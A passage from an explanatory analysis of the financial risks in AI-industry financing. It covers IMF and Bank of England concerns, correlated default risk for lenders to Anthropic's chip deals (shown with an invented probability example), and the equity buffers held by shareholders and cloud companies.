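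Investors' borrowing can spread losses to other markets. Suppose a hedge fund has $100 of its own money, borrows $200 and buys $300 of investments. If those investments fall by 10%, the fund has $70 of its own money left. To bring its investments back down to three times that amount, it has to sell $60 of them, and it may choose government bonds because they are the easiest to sell. The Bank of England thinks hedge funds made the recent market falls worse by reducing their borrowing, and that a more severe shock could push them to sell government bonds too.

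*Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes the International Monetary Fund's review of 14 circular financing deals made since 2023. The deals involved about $300 billion of equity investment and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. If one of the funded companies got into trouble, its suppliers would expect less revenue, their stakes in it would lose value, and the debt behind the deals would become riskier.

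According to 耿 and 刘 (2026), in *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险*, the IMF thinks a fall in AI shares wouldn't necessarily threaten the financial system, but would if existing weaknesses made the fall worse. The IMF wants governments to limit borrowing in AI and private credit, and to limit funds that hold slow-to-sell loans but let investors withdraw their money quickly.

All three institutions think AI financing makes the financial system more fragile, but none of them predicts a crisis. Their totals measure the size of the obligations but not the chance that a developer will default.

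### When everything falls at once

The rent, the chips and Broadcom's guarantee protect a lender to one of Anthropic's SPVs. These protections are much weaker if the same event can damage all three. A general fall in demand for AI would reduce Anthropic's income, the resale price of the chips and Broadcom's profits at the same time.

Here is an invented example. Demand for AI collapses in 5% of years, and each problem is much more likely in those years:

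| | In a slump | In other years | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer defaults | 50% | 1.6% | 4% |
| Chips sell for too little to repay senior lenders | 90% | 10% | 14% |
| Guarantor can't pay | 10% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

In the example, the three problems happen together about once in 444 years, so senior lenders are fairly safe. An analyst who treated the problems as independent would multiply their overall chances and get about once in 30,000 years, underestimating the lenders' risk by a factor of nearly 70. The error is so large because almost all of the danger comes from slumps.

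A developer's default would be much less dangerous if it were caused by a rival's success rather than a general slump, because the rival would need more chips. Lenders that spread their money across several developers would be protected if a rival succeeded, but not in a general slump.

The close link between these companies' fortunes is already visible in share prices. The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value in October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026), while borrowing also became more expensive for AI developers. Rising interest rates probably contributed to both, so the fall doesn't prove that investors had lost faith in AI.

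Amazon's accounts show the same link when prices rise. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon recorded a $16.8 billion gain from Anthropic's higher valuation, equal to more than half of Amazon's net income (Ficenec, 2026, *Have delayed mega-IPOs intensified pressure on AI funding?*). The $12.3 billion increase mentioned earlier is probably only part of that gain. A fall in Anthropic's value would lower Amazon's profits in the same way.

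### How much can shareholders absorb?

The main reason to expect a milder outcome is that much of the money is equity, so shareholders would bear the first losses. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by its October filing, mostly from shareholders, and November's share sales added $117.6 billion, for a total of about $259 billion. The debt for its chips and the five data centres is roughly $113 billion. At the offer price, its shares were worth $1.10 trillion, about 11 times the debt in its two chip deals. If the company failed, shareholders would lose far more than lenders, and many of those shareholders would be ordinary savers who own the shares through pension and index funds.

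The largest cloud companies can absorb losses too. The Star's *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now* (2026) reports that John Williams, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, said in August that he wasn't very worried about AI borrowing because companies with high earnings were doing it. Ficenec's figures partly support Williams. At the end of 2025, long-term debt equaled 16% of shareholders' equity at Amazon and 12% at Microsoft, much lower than in 2020.

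Those ratios leave out most of what the companies have promised to spend. Microsoft's debt, leases, construction contracts and purchase commitments came to $397 billion, or 116% of its equity. Amazon's free cash flow fell from $26 billion in the year to March 2025 to $1 billion in the year to March 2026. Both companies are still very profitable, but they have less spare cash to cover a customer's default than their profits suggest.

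Equity also protects some lenders much better than others. In the June chip deal, lenders provided $34.5 billion for racks that cost about $35 billion, so equity could absorb only a very small fall in the racks' value. Debt was more than twice as large as equity in the 14 deals the IMF reviewed.

Anthropic's equity gives these lenders time. Even with no revenue, the $131 billion of cash in its first filing and the proceeds of November's sales would cover about two years of computing commitments at their 2028 to 2030 average. In that time Anthropic would repay more than a third of a five-year chip loan, and Broadcom's possible loss would shrink along with the debt.
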